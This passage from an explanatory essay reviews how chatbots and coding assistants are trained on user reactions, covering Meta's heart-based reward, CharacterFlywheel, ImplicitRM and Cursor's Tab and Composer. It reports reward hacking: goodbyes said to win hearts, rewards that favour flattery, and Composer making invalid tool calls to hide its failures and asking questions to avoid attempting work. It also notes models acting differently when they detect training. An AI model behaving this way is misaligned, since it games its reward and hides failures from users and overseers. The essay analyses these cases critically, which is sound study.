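Cowen's claim also depends on preference labels failing to scale. Hou, Du and colleagues found some support for this in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024). They trained models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning helped quickly at first, but further training on a collection of more than 200,000 prompts added little, even though the reward kept rising. Larger models also gained less. With the same reward model, the average improvement fell from 4.4 per cent for the smallest to 1.9 per cent for the largest.

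The reward model, by contrast, kept improving with more training data, especially when the extra data consisted of new questions rather than more answers to old ones. Hou and colleagues blamed the disappointing results partly on errors in the reward model, and a reward model trained on smiles or return visits would have errors too. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 study, found that performance fell when the researchers added more newly collected prompts. They attributed the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

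Alibaba's Qwen team tested whether more user votes make a better reward model. For *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more votes as the better one. More data steadily improved the reward model's ability to spot subtle flaws. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, also kept improving on questions with definite answers. No model improved on tests of subjective preference as the data grew.

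Style was part of the reason, because the reward model relied less on length as training went on, while some of the people and AI judges behind the tests favoured longer answers. Correcting for this still did not produce an upward trend. Scores also varied by forum. With 800,000 pairs from each, the RewardBench score was 84.4 for Stack Exchange, 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Subjective preference is closer than factual accuracy to what Cowen wants to measure, so its failure to improve is a concern for his plan. However, votes about programming questions may be a poor guide to subjective preference.

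The most direct comparison with Chai comes from Aouad and colleagues' experiments with simulated raters. In their main test, the square root of a logarithm fitted best, explaining 99.2 per cent of the variation, but a plain logarithm, the shape of Chai's curve, explained 99.0 per cent. Preference labels and Chai's reactions thus show the same kind of diminishing return. The trend also held when the researchers made the labels noisy enough to reverse a third of them. This is encouraging for anyone who works with messy logs, but only as far as the errors are random. More data does not average out errors that all go in the same direction, such as complaints about proper refusals.

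### Three claims about scale

The claim that reactions are cheaper than labels is well supported. Chai reports that normal use of its app produced 14 million retries and 6 million ends of conversations every day. The expense is instead in interpreting the reactions, since WildReward needed a large language model to read the follow-up messages and RLHI needed a reward model to filter them. Both still cost much less than paying people to do the same work.

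Reward models also improve, within limits, as reactions accumulate. Chai's curve is strong evidence for this because it comes from randomised tests with real users, and WildReward's results also support it. But these studies don't support Cowen's contrast with RLHF, since reward models trained on preference labels improve in much the same way. None of the teams trained one reward model on reactions and another on labels for the same chatbot, then compared both against what users said later. Reactions are more plentiful than labels, but without that test there is no proof that a further tenfold increase in reactions improves a reward model more than the same increase in labels.

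Evidence that the chatbot keeps getting better for people is much weaker. Chai's users talked for longer and more of them came back, but the tests did not measure whether they were glad they had, or what they would have done with the time otherwise. BlenderBot gives a reason to doubt that longer chats are enough, because rewarding it for getting any answer at all from users made it more controversial without making people prefer its replies.

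## Meta: heart reactions and continued chats as reward

Meta's researchers have published two papers on training chatbots on how the company's users behave, and tested the chatbots on live traffic. Han and colleagues rewarded the Meta AI assistant for replies likely to get a heart. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both teams also used preference labels, so together the papers are the fullest public comparison of user signals and preference labels at one company.

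### Why hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but Meta's traffic was high enough to produce as many hearts as they needed.

To check whether hearts were linked to long-term retention, the team looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users who gave hearts were more likely to still be active, even after the team controlled for the number of prompts they sent and images they requested on the first day. Thumbs-up reactions were less strongly linked to retention, and users who gave a thumbs-down were more likely to leave.

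This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. People who already like the assistant may both give hearts and come back, whatever it says to them. The live test assigned versions at random, so it could have answered this question, but Han and colleagues report only its effect on hearts.

The team also read replies that had received hearts. Most were encouraging messages, friendly endings to conversations, or facts that seemed correct. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and help with personal writing.

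### Predicting a heart

The reward model, P[Love], estimates the chance that a reply will get a heart. The team trained it on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the team included 100,000. As a result, P[Love] greatly overestimates how often people give hearts, but this does no harm when engineers only compare replies with each other.

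P[Love] scores a reply that got a heart higher than one that didn't 85 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. However, nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts, and a score can stop predicting hearts accurately once a model is trained to raise it.

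To test how much it matters that logs hold only one answer per prompt, the team kept one answer, chosen at random, from each pair in a public collection of preference labels from Anthropic. They marked it 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on full pairs. With more than 100,000 examples, the gap became marginal.

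This supports Cowen's view that plentiful data can make up for a cruder format. But the experiment left out the harder problems with hearts, because every mark came from a rater who had compared both answers. Most satisfied users give no heart, and some people give one for reasons unrelated to the reply.

### Three rewards at once

Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on three rewards, which were helpfulness, safety and P[Love]. The helpfulness and safety reward models came from preference labels. The weights were always 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the weight for P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own prompts, so the safety model, for instance, scored replies to harmful requests. The policy wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score.

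P[Love] scores refusals low because users rarely give them a heart, even when a refusal is proper. The team tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward to offset the low scores.

Meta then gave each of the three versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts per version. The table combines the live results with tests on fixed sets of prompts.

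| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise in hearts at the higher weight is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7 per cent rise at the lower weight is less certain. It is only narrowly significant by the usual test (p = 0.034), and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. One person may send dozens of prompts, so a few enthusiastic users could have given many of the 97 extra hearts.

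Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher. Those percentages mean little, because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. At the higher weight the score fell by 0.25, which implies that a rater would prefer the original model's reply about 56 per cent of the time. At the lower weight the figure is 52 per cent. The loss per reply is therefore small, but it applies to every reply, and the visible gain was 28 more hearts for every 100,000 replies. For each heart there may be many pleased users who pressed nothing, but the test could not count them.

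The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Pang and colleagues had also made a chatbot friendlier by rewarding joyful responses.

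### Saying goodbye to earn a heart

The most visible fault was that the assistant kept ending conversations. People often give a heart to close a conversation after the useful part is over, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. P[Love] therefore learned to score goodbyes highly. Both versions trained on it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

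At the higher weight, the assistant said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish, and again each time the user typed more. In another case, a user greeted the assistant mid-conversation, and a model trained for hearts replied that it had been nice chatting. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole without doing what the designers wanted. Compared with the original model, the higher-weight version produced about 20,800 more replies containing "bye" per million, and 280 more hearts.

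Gao and colleagues studied a case where the reward model's score rose while the true score fell. In Meta's case, users' actual heart reactions rose along with the predicted ones, so P[Love] largely predicted users' behaviour correctly. A more accurate P[Love] might stop the model from saying goodbye in reply to gibberish, since those replies can't have earned many hearts. It would still score a warm farewell above a useful question, because users prefer the farewell.

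Han and colleagues suggest counting the predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye would then earn the heart reward only if the helpfulness model scored it highly, so preference labels would limit the pursuit of hearts. They leave this for future work and meanwhile recommend trying several weights and keeping the heart reward low.

### The CharacterFlywheel cycle

The second project concerned characters that users create and share, such as a fictional friend or a role-play partner. Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by the spring of 2025. The team started from Llama 3.1, again with 70 billion parameters, and repeated the same cycle for each version.

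1. Engineers sample recent conversations, filter them for privacy and safety, and drop near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3 per cent of the sample, however popular it is.
2. Annotators compare two possible replies and mark the more engaging one. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from these preference labels.
3. Several existing models write new replies to recent prompts. The reward model picks the best reply to each, and those that score above a threshold become examples for the new version to imitate. This is called rejection sampling.
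4. The new version learns from the examples, goes through a short round of direct preference optimisation to fix urgent problems of safety and style, and then trains by reinforcement learning, with preference labels as the main source of reward.
5. Randomly chosen users get the new version for a week while a control group keeps the current one.

The annotators judged how engaging a reply was, so preference labels and user signals were two ways of estimating the same thing. The project can't show whether labels for another quality, such as honesty or kindness, would have led to a different chatbot.

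The preference labels went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 correctly predicted only half of the choices in the November batch that annotators made while chatting live with the characters, which is no better than guessing. Adding the newer labels raised this to 63 per cent. Meta therefore had to keep buying labels, which adds to the expense of using them.

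Annotators also disagreed with each other. In a separate experiment, the reward model's accuracy on pairs with a single randomly chosen label stayed at about 59 or 60 per cent after training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67 to 71 per cent, an improvement that noise in the single labels had hidden.

Users' conversations were a useful source of training prompts even without reactions. The team trained the same starting model twice by reinforcement learning, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from older versions. Training on the newer prompts led to 10.6 per cent more engagement per active user.

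### What Meta counted as success

Meta judged each version by two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among those who used it at all:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{D},\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of people with } S_i>0}$$

Here n is the number of people in the group, D the number of days in the test, d the number of days a person was active, and S a person's total use, such as messages sent.

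Suppose in one week Maya chats every day and sends 90 messages, Tom chats on two days and sends 10, and Ines never opens the app. Breadth is 9 active days out of a possible 21, or 43 per cent, and depth is 100 messages divided by the two people who chatted, or 50. If Tom gives up the app, breadth falls to 33 per cent and depth rises to 90, although nobody has sent more messages. So a rise in depth is good news for Meta only if breadth does not fall.

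Nie and colleagues say the product is for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they tested for engagement. Maya's 90 messages count the same whether the week left her happier or she was neglecting her friends. The team also tracked refusals, preachy replies and instruction violations, which describe the chatbot's behavior, but did not ask users how they were doing.

### Eight launches and the failure of version 12

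The table gives the results for the eight versions after the public launch. An asterisk marks a change whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. The last two columns show how often a reward model trained on preference labels scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's, first in users' conversations and then in conversations from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model favours it (users) | Reward model favours it (internal) |
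|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight launches as raising engagement. The detailed figures are slightly less favourable, because version 8 had a small fall in breadth and no clear gain in depth. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had clear gains in both.

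Some of the improvement came from adding pictures rather than from better replies. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which alone raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, as much as that version's whole gain. Version 10 let characters send pictures unasked, which the team calls the main reason for that version's success.

Before release, the reward model scored version 12 above version 11 in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' conversations, the highest figure of any launch. After release, depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth hardly changed. In hindsight, the internal conversations had given a warning, since the reward model scored version 12 higher in only 43.7 per cent of those comparisons.

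Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning had pushed version 12 towards kinds of reply that were rare in the reward model's training data and that it scored unreliably. They also mention overuse of emojis, but according to their appendix, 16.7 per cent of version 12's replies contained emojis, hardly more than version 11's 15.9 per cent and fewer than version 10's 20.2 per cent. The reward model that misjudged version 12 was trained on annotators' comparisons, so this failure counts against preference labels at least as much as against user signals.

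In response, the team decided that a new version should win less than 65 per cent of the reward model's comparisons with its predecessor, and ideally about 60 per cent. A higher figure suggests that training has gone further than the reward model can be trusted. The team also treats a large gap between the user and internal figures as a warning.

There is little evidence for 65 per cent in particular. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it in users' conversations and were among the most successful launches. The gap between the two figures distinguishes version 12 much better, because it was 27 points for that version and 11 or less for every other launch. But there was only one failure, so either rule could fit by chance.

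### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

Alongside the preference labels, the team trained classifiers to predict five things a user might do after a reply.

| Signal | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Continue | Sends another message within ten minutes |
| Love | Reacts with a heart |
| Thumbs up | Reacts with a thumbs-up |
| Thumbs down | Reacts with a thumbs-down |
| Feedback | Writes a comment about the reply |

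Meta kept only the "continue" and "thumbs up" predictions and used them as extra scores when choosing example replies for the model to imitate. In a small study, both had ranked versions largely the same way as the preference-based reward model. Both also trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so Meta might not have been able to tell from them that version 12 would fail.

Nie and colleagues found four faults that made the signals unsafe to use directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. One is that feedback can be delayed. Suppose someone asks for a birthday poem, the chatbot asks who it is for, and the user gives the finished poem a thumbs-up. The question improved the poem but got no thumbs-up itself, so a classifier trained on such cases scores an immediate long answer higher than a short question.

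Another problem is that thumbs tend to come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the classifier learns to reward flattery. Han and colleagues had the same problem with hearts, and Nie and colleagues compare it to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies with what people are doing, and is very different for romantic role-play and image requests, for example. A classifier can therefore predict a thumbs-up or thumbs-down quite well by recognising the activity, without learning anything about the quality of the reply.

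Finally, the classifiers relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed. If someone has been laughing for ten messages, the eleventh reply gets a high score even if it is dull.

These observations are about the classifiers, so they are weaker evidence than a live test of the same model trained with and without the signals. Han and colleagues trained directly on predicted hearts, and at the lower weight they saw no obvious repetition of goodbyes. Meta's caution with the characters still makes sense, because a flawed signal does less damage when it only helps choose among replies written by existing models, as in Chai's tests.

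Choosing the reward carefully doesn't prevent every unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, the team deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so the scores could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the policy was imitating earlier messages in its training conversations.

### Selection bias: when people like an answer but don't react

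The uneven ratios that Nie and colleagues noticed are an example of selection bias, the same problem that makes people copy recipes more readily than condolences. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues built to correct for it, treats a reaction, such as copying an answer, as the product of two hidden events: the user likes the answer, and the user is inclined to act. If r is the chance of the first and t the chance of the second, then

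$$P(\text{copied})=r\,t$$

Suppose 60 per cent of users like a chatbot's recipes and the same share like its condolences. Half of those who like a recipe copy it, but only one in twenty of those who like a condolence message do. For 1,000 answers of each kind, the four possible groups are as follows.

| | Recipes | Condolences |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, user inclined to copy (copied) | 300 | 30 |
| Liked, user not inclined to copy | 300 | 570 |
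| Disliked, user inclined to copy | 200 | 20 |
| Disliked, user not inclined to copy | 200 | 380 |

The log records only the copies, 300 for recipes and 30 for condolences. A naive reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure scores recipes at 0.30 and condolences at 0.03, a tenfold difference, even though people like both equally. P[Love] also treats the 99.9 per cent of replies that get no heart as failures.

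The bias does less damage when training compares several drafts for the same prompt, because those drafts usually share a topic. It still matters when people react more readily to some drafts than to others. For example, a goodbye and a follow-up question can both answer the same message, and users give hearts to goodbyes.

ImplicitRM corrects the score by estimating how many uncopied answers people liked anyway:

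$$P(\text{liked}\mid\text{not copied})=\frac{r(1-t)}{1-rt}$$

For recipes this is 0.30/0.70, or 43 per cent, and for condolences 0.57/0.97, or 59 per cent. During training, each uncopied recipe then counts as 43 per cent liked and 57 per cent disliked, instead of simply disliked. The 700 uncopied recipes add 300 likes to the 300 from copied ones, and the 970 uncopied condolences add 570 to the 30 from copied ones. Both kinds therefore get 600 likes out of 1,000, which gives the correct score of 0.60.

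### What the correction assumes

The calculation used the true values of r and t, which logs don't contain. ImplicitRM estimates them with two small neural networks. It divides the uncopied answers among the groups using the networks' current estimates, retrains both networks on that division, and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are already correct.

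That condition is hard to meet. A copying rate of 3 per cent for condolences could mean that 60 per cent of people like them and 5 per cent of those people copy them, or that only 3 per cent like them and all of those people copy them. If the networks start from the second guess, the formula implies that nobody liked an uncopied condolence, and for condolences considered alone the estimates never change. Any other pair of starting values that multiply to 0.03 also stays the same. The estimates can change only through what the networks carry over from other kinds of answer.

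The proof also assumes that, for a given answer, how inclined people are to copy is unrelated to whether they like it. This fails if the people who copy answers into reports are also the hardest to please. The proof further assumes that people copy only what they like, but someone may copy a wrong answer by accident or to show a colleague. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem of accidental clicks.

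Search engines have a similar problem, because people click on results near the top partly because they see them first. In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out when a click log is enough to separate a page's relevance from the chance that anyone looks at it. Suppose people click on a page 30 per cent of the time when it is in first place and 10 per cent when it is in third. Since the page is the same, third place must get a third as much attention as first. If people click on another page 15 per cent of the time in third place, they would click on it 45 per cent of the time in first, so it is more relevant than the first page.

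This works because one page appeared in both places. Chen and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, relevance can be recovered up to a common scale if and only if such shared pages link all the places, directly or through a chain. If each page appears only under conditions that no other page shares, a model can rate all pages as equally relevant, attribute every difference in clicks to the conditions, and still predict the clicks perfectly. To fix this, they propose swapping a few results between positions and collecting more clicks.

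A chatbot company can't swap so easily. Users are reluctant to copy a condolence because it is a condolence, and the company can't present it to them as a recipe. Both of ImplicitRM's networks also read the same prompt and answer, so the data don't cleanly separate what affects liking from what affects copying. Asking a few hundred users whether they liked the condolences would help more. If 60 per cent said yes, a copying rate of 3 per cent would imply that one in twenty of those who liked the condolences had copied them, which would give the correction a sound starting point. The company would again have to pay for deliberate judgements, though far fewer than RLHF needs.

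Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public collections of rated answers, hiding the ratings and simulating the copying. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained.

| Collection | Naive model | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

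They also used the reward models to train a small version of Qwen to refuse harmful requests. On one safety test, Qwen scored 0.93 after training with ImplicitRM, 0.84 with the naive model and 0.91 with the best competing method.

The simulated data was easier to learn from than a real log because, as the appendix describes it, every answer that people liked had the same chance of being copied, whatever its kind. With enough data, a naive model would then rank the answers correctly but score them all too low, a much smaller error than rating recipes ten times as high as condolences. The results are good evidence that silence should not count as dislike. ImplicitRM still needs to be tested on whether it can correct for differences in how often people copy different kinds of answer, ideally using real chats whose users have also said which answers they liked.

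## Cursor: rewarding a coding assistant for what programmers keep

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. Its makers trained two of its models on how programmers respond to its code, such as whether they accept a suggestion or later undo an edit. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported at the end of November that the product's new name is Grok Build.

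Hearts and smiles show how people feel about an answer, but programmers can keep or delete an assistant's code based on whether it works, regardless of how they feel about the assistant.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

The simpler of the two models, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit. If someone starts a line that multiplies a price, Tab may suggest the word "quantity", and pressing the Tab key inserts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day.

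Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model could not predict what the programmer will do next. In those cases Tab should show nothing. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, filtered its suggestions with a separate small statistical model that scored each one on eleven features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Jackson and colleagues wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing, so they used reinforcement learning.

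They illustrate the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is above zero only when p is above 25 per cent.

| Chance of acceptance | Average reward if shown | Reward if not shown | Better choice |
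|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | 0 | Show nothing |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 40% | +0.15 | 0 | Show it |
| 80% | +0.55 | 0 | Show it |

The same method works for any threshold t. If an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 1 − t and a rejected one gets −t, the average reward is p − t. Copilot's threshold of 15 per cent would correspond to rewards of 0.85 and −0.15. Without the penalty for rejection, a model would get the most reward by making suggestions all the time.

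Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility that Tab will jump to another place in the code and make further suggestions there. Size matters because, under the simple rule, Tab could split one obvious completion into five short ones and earn 0.75 for each.

### A new model every two hours

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which makes actions more or less probable according to the reward they earned. The direction of each adjustment comes from the formula

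$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here J is the average reward, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and π is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s (the state of the user's code). The gradient on the right is the change in θ that would make that action more likely. The formula multiplies this change by the reward, then averages over many requests.

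Suppose Tab shows a certain kind of suggestion 100 times and programmers accept 20. The acceptances push its probability up by 20 × 0.75 = 15 units, and the rejections push it down by 80 × 0.25 = 20. The net change is 5 units down, so Tab will make that kind of suggestion less often. The engineers don't have to give the model the 20 per cent acceptance rate.

The average has to come from the current model's behaviour. After an adjustment, the old acceptances and rejections are reactions to the previous version, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects fresh ones. Each round took one and a half to two hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab receives 25 to 33 million in that time, although it doesn't show a suggestion for all of them.

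The Tab model that Cursor made its default in September 2025 showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the second figure is also a relative change, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If programmers used to accept 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790 and accept about 303, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Training therefore seems to have removed mostly suggestions that people didn't want, which helps anyone trying to concentrate but isn't evidence that Tab's code became more correct.

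Acceptance also avoids some of the problems with hearts. Every suggestion shown gets a response within moments, so engineers don't have to guess what silence means or which of forty replies to credit. Jackson and colleagues contrast their approach with how most other companies train, which is on fixed datasets or on answers that people are paid to label. They don't report how Tab's improvement varied with the number of reactions, so their results don't show whether the method scales.

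### Composer and the code that stays

Cursor introduced Composer in October 2025 as an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps. For example, it can add a search box to a website by reading files, editing several of them and running commands. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, where the computer is easy to imitate but the person giving the instructions is not. Federico Cassano, one of Composer's researchers, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect whether its environment is fake, and behaves differently in training than in real use.

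In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a further stage of training at Cursor that takes place while programmers use the model. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the model. The new version must then pass tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The cycle takes about five hours. Rewards from live use are noisy, so each adjustment needs a large batch of data. The team also worries that training on an older version's data would make over-optimisation more likely.

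Cursor has not published the full reward, but it has described how it judges an agent's work. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define the "Keep Rate" as the share of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's code after fixed intervals. A low rate means users had to correct the code themselves or ask the agent to fix it. A language model also reads each user's reply. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting in an error report counts as a bad one. Heule and Katz used these measures to compare versions of the software around the model, and Composer's live tests used similar measures.

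In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits persisted in the code 2.28 per cent more often after this training. If 80 of every 100 edits had persisted before, about 82 would persist now. Users also sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give neither the number of users nor the margins of error, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement could be chance. They also don't say how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

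### Earning reward without doing the work

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards by not attempting the work. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. The engineers had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. The engineers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as bad.

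The other involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is helpful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made further questions a disadvantage, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The engineers noticed this because they were monitoring the editing rate, and they changed the reward to stabilise it.

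Tab's arithmetic can explain both faults. Suppose Composer earned 0.75 for an edit that stayed and −0.25 for one that the user removed. An edit with a 10 per cent chance of staying would earn −0.15 on average, while a question or a discarded example would earn zero. Tab is right to do nothing in this situation, because nobody asked for a suggestion, but a programmer who has asked Composer for a search box wants an attempt, or at least an honest report that it failed.

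Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk in live training than in a simulation, because the model can exploit faults anywhere in the system that collects and interprets reactions. But they also think cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when the work isn't done, while a simulation just gives the model a higher score. The clarifying questions only partly support this, since the reward was encouraging them and the engineers discovered the problem through a separate measure of editing.

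### Why this may be safer than rewarding a smile

Programmers usually run the code they asked for, and whether it crashes doesn't depend on how they feel about the assistant. At Meta, a warm goodbye was enough to earn a heart, but to earn a reward for persistence, Composer generally has to write code that the programmer keeps after trying to use it. Programmers also have their own goals, so they have a reason to remove bad code even if they enjoyed the conversation.

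This protection is stronger for Composer than for Tab. Programmers accept or reject a Tab suggestion in a moment, often before they can run it, so Tab's reward mainly reflects whether the code looks right. They may also accept a suggestion because correcting it is quicker than typing the code from scratch, which still counts as a full success in the published version of the reward.

Even persistence is a useful signal only if somebody checks the code. A programmer who never opens the edited files will keep nearly everything, and a confident but false report from the assistant that all is well could prevent complaints for a while. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) studied 182 open-source projects and found that for every additional 10 percentage points of changes a project accepted without review, the maintenance burden of AI-written code was about 6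 per cent higher on average. This is a correlation, and careless projects may differ in other ways, but it suggests that persistence means less where fewer people look at the code.

### Does accepted code last?

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, independent researchers Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines of AI-written code after programmers accepted them into 215 open-source projects. The table shows the share of lines that nobody had changed after three weeks.

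| Who wrote the code | Unchanged after three weeks |
|---|---|
| Cursor | 77.2% |
| Claude Code | 81.8% |
| Devin | 88.6% |
| People | 91.7% |
| Codex | 93.2% |
| Copilot | 96.1% |

Cursor comes last, but much of this may be because people used the tools in different projects, and code is rewritten far more often in some projects than in others. When Rahman and colleagues compared AI-written and human code within the same projects, only Copilot's code differed clearly from human code, and it lasted longer. The data can't show whether Cursor's live training helped, because the contributions were made before August 2025, and the new Tab model and Composer came later.

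The study also shows how much a measure of persistence depends on its definition. Tracking code by line number, which counts a line as changed when someone inserts text above it, produced about twice as many changes as following the line itself. Nearly a fifth of the changes to the text of lines affected only spacing. One contribution held 41.7 per cent of all the lines by Devin, another coding agent, so counting every line equally gave it a large influence on the results. A company that rewards persistence has to make the same choices, and bad ones may penalise a model because the user's software tidied the spacing, or reward it for one large file that nobody opened again.

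Programmers also rewrite good code when they add features, so a change doesn't always mean the code failed. Xia and Miller therefore separated repairs from other changes. AI-written and human-written code needed about the same amount of maintenance overall, but AI-written code had a 46 per cent higher rate of corrective maintenance, which includes fixing bugs and undoing changes. AI-written code also introduced more security weaknesses.

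This finding is less certain than it appears, because it depends on how researchers decide which changes count as repairs. Rahman and colleagues tried a similar analysis on their own data. The repair rate for AI-written code was 32 per cent lower than for human code when they sorted changes mainly by keywords, but 37 per cent higher when they used language models to sort them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

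Xia and Miller also describe a study by He and others of 807 projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up for a time, but the code became more complex and automatic checks gave more warnings. Both problems lasted and eventually slowed the projects down. Programmers had kept this code, so it would have counted as a success under a reward for kept code.

### Faults that appear after the reward

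Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but code lasts much longer. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) cites a study of 89 long-lived projects in which the median line survived about 2.4 years. The risk of deletion was highest when lines were new, so early feedback is more informative than the gap between an hour and 2.4 years suggests. It will show that a program doesn't start, but probably not that it has a security hole an attacker will find months later.

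If nobody notices a fault of this kind, such as a security hole, it stays in the project along with the line that contains it, and a Keep Rate would count that line as a success. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checks whether problems introduced by AI-written code are still present in the latest version of a project, and it counts such a hole as lasting damage.

Cursor could wait longer before assigning a reward, but this conflicts with its need for fresh data. If it released a version every five hours, a reward based on whether code survived three weeks would arrive about a hundred versions later. By then, programmers would have changed much of the surrounding code, making it harder to tell whether the original edit caused a fault. Jackson and colleagues expect the delay to grow anyway, as agents take on jobs that last for hours before the user returns. They think this feedback will be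 rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

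## Spotify and Kuaishou: rewards that arrive days or weeks later

Companies that recommend podcasts and videos have the longest record of training on delayed signs of satisfaction. Spotify rewards some podcast recommendations based on what people listen to over the next 60 days. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, gives its recommender a higher reward the sooner people reopen the app. These are the closest large-scale systems to what Cowen wants, which is to reward AI over days, but both companies measured how much people used the product, not whether they were better off.

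### Sixty days of listening

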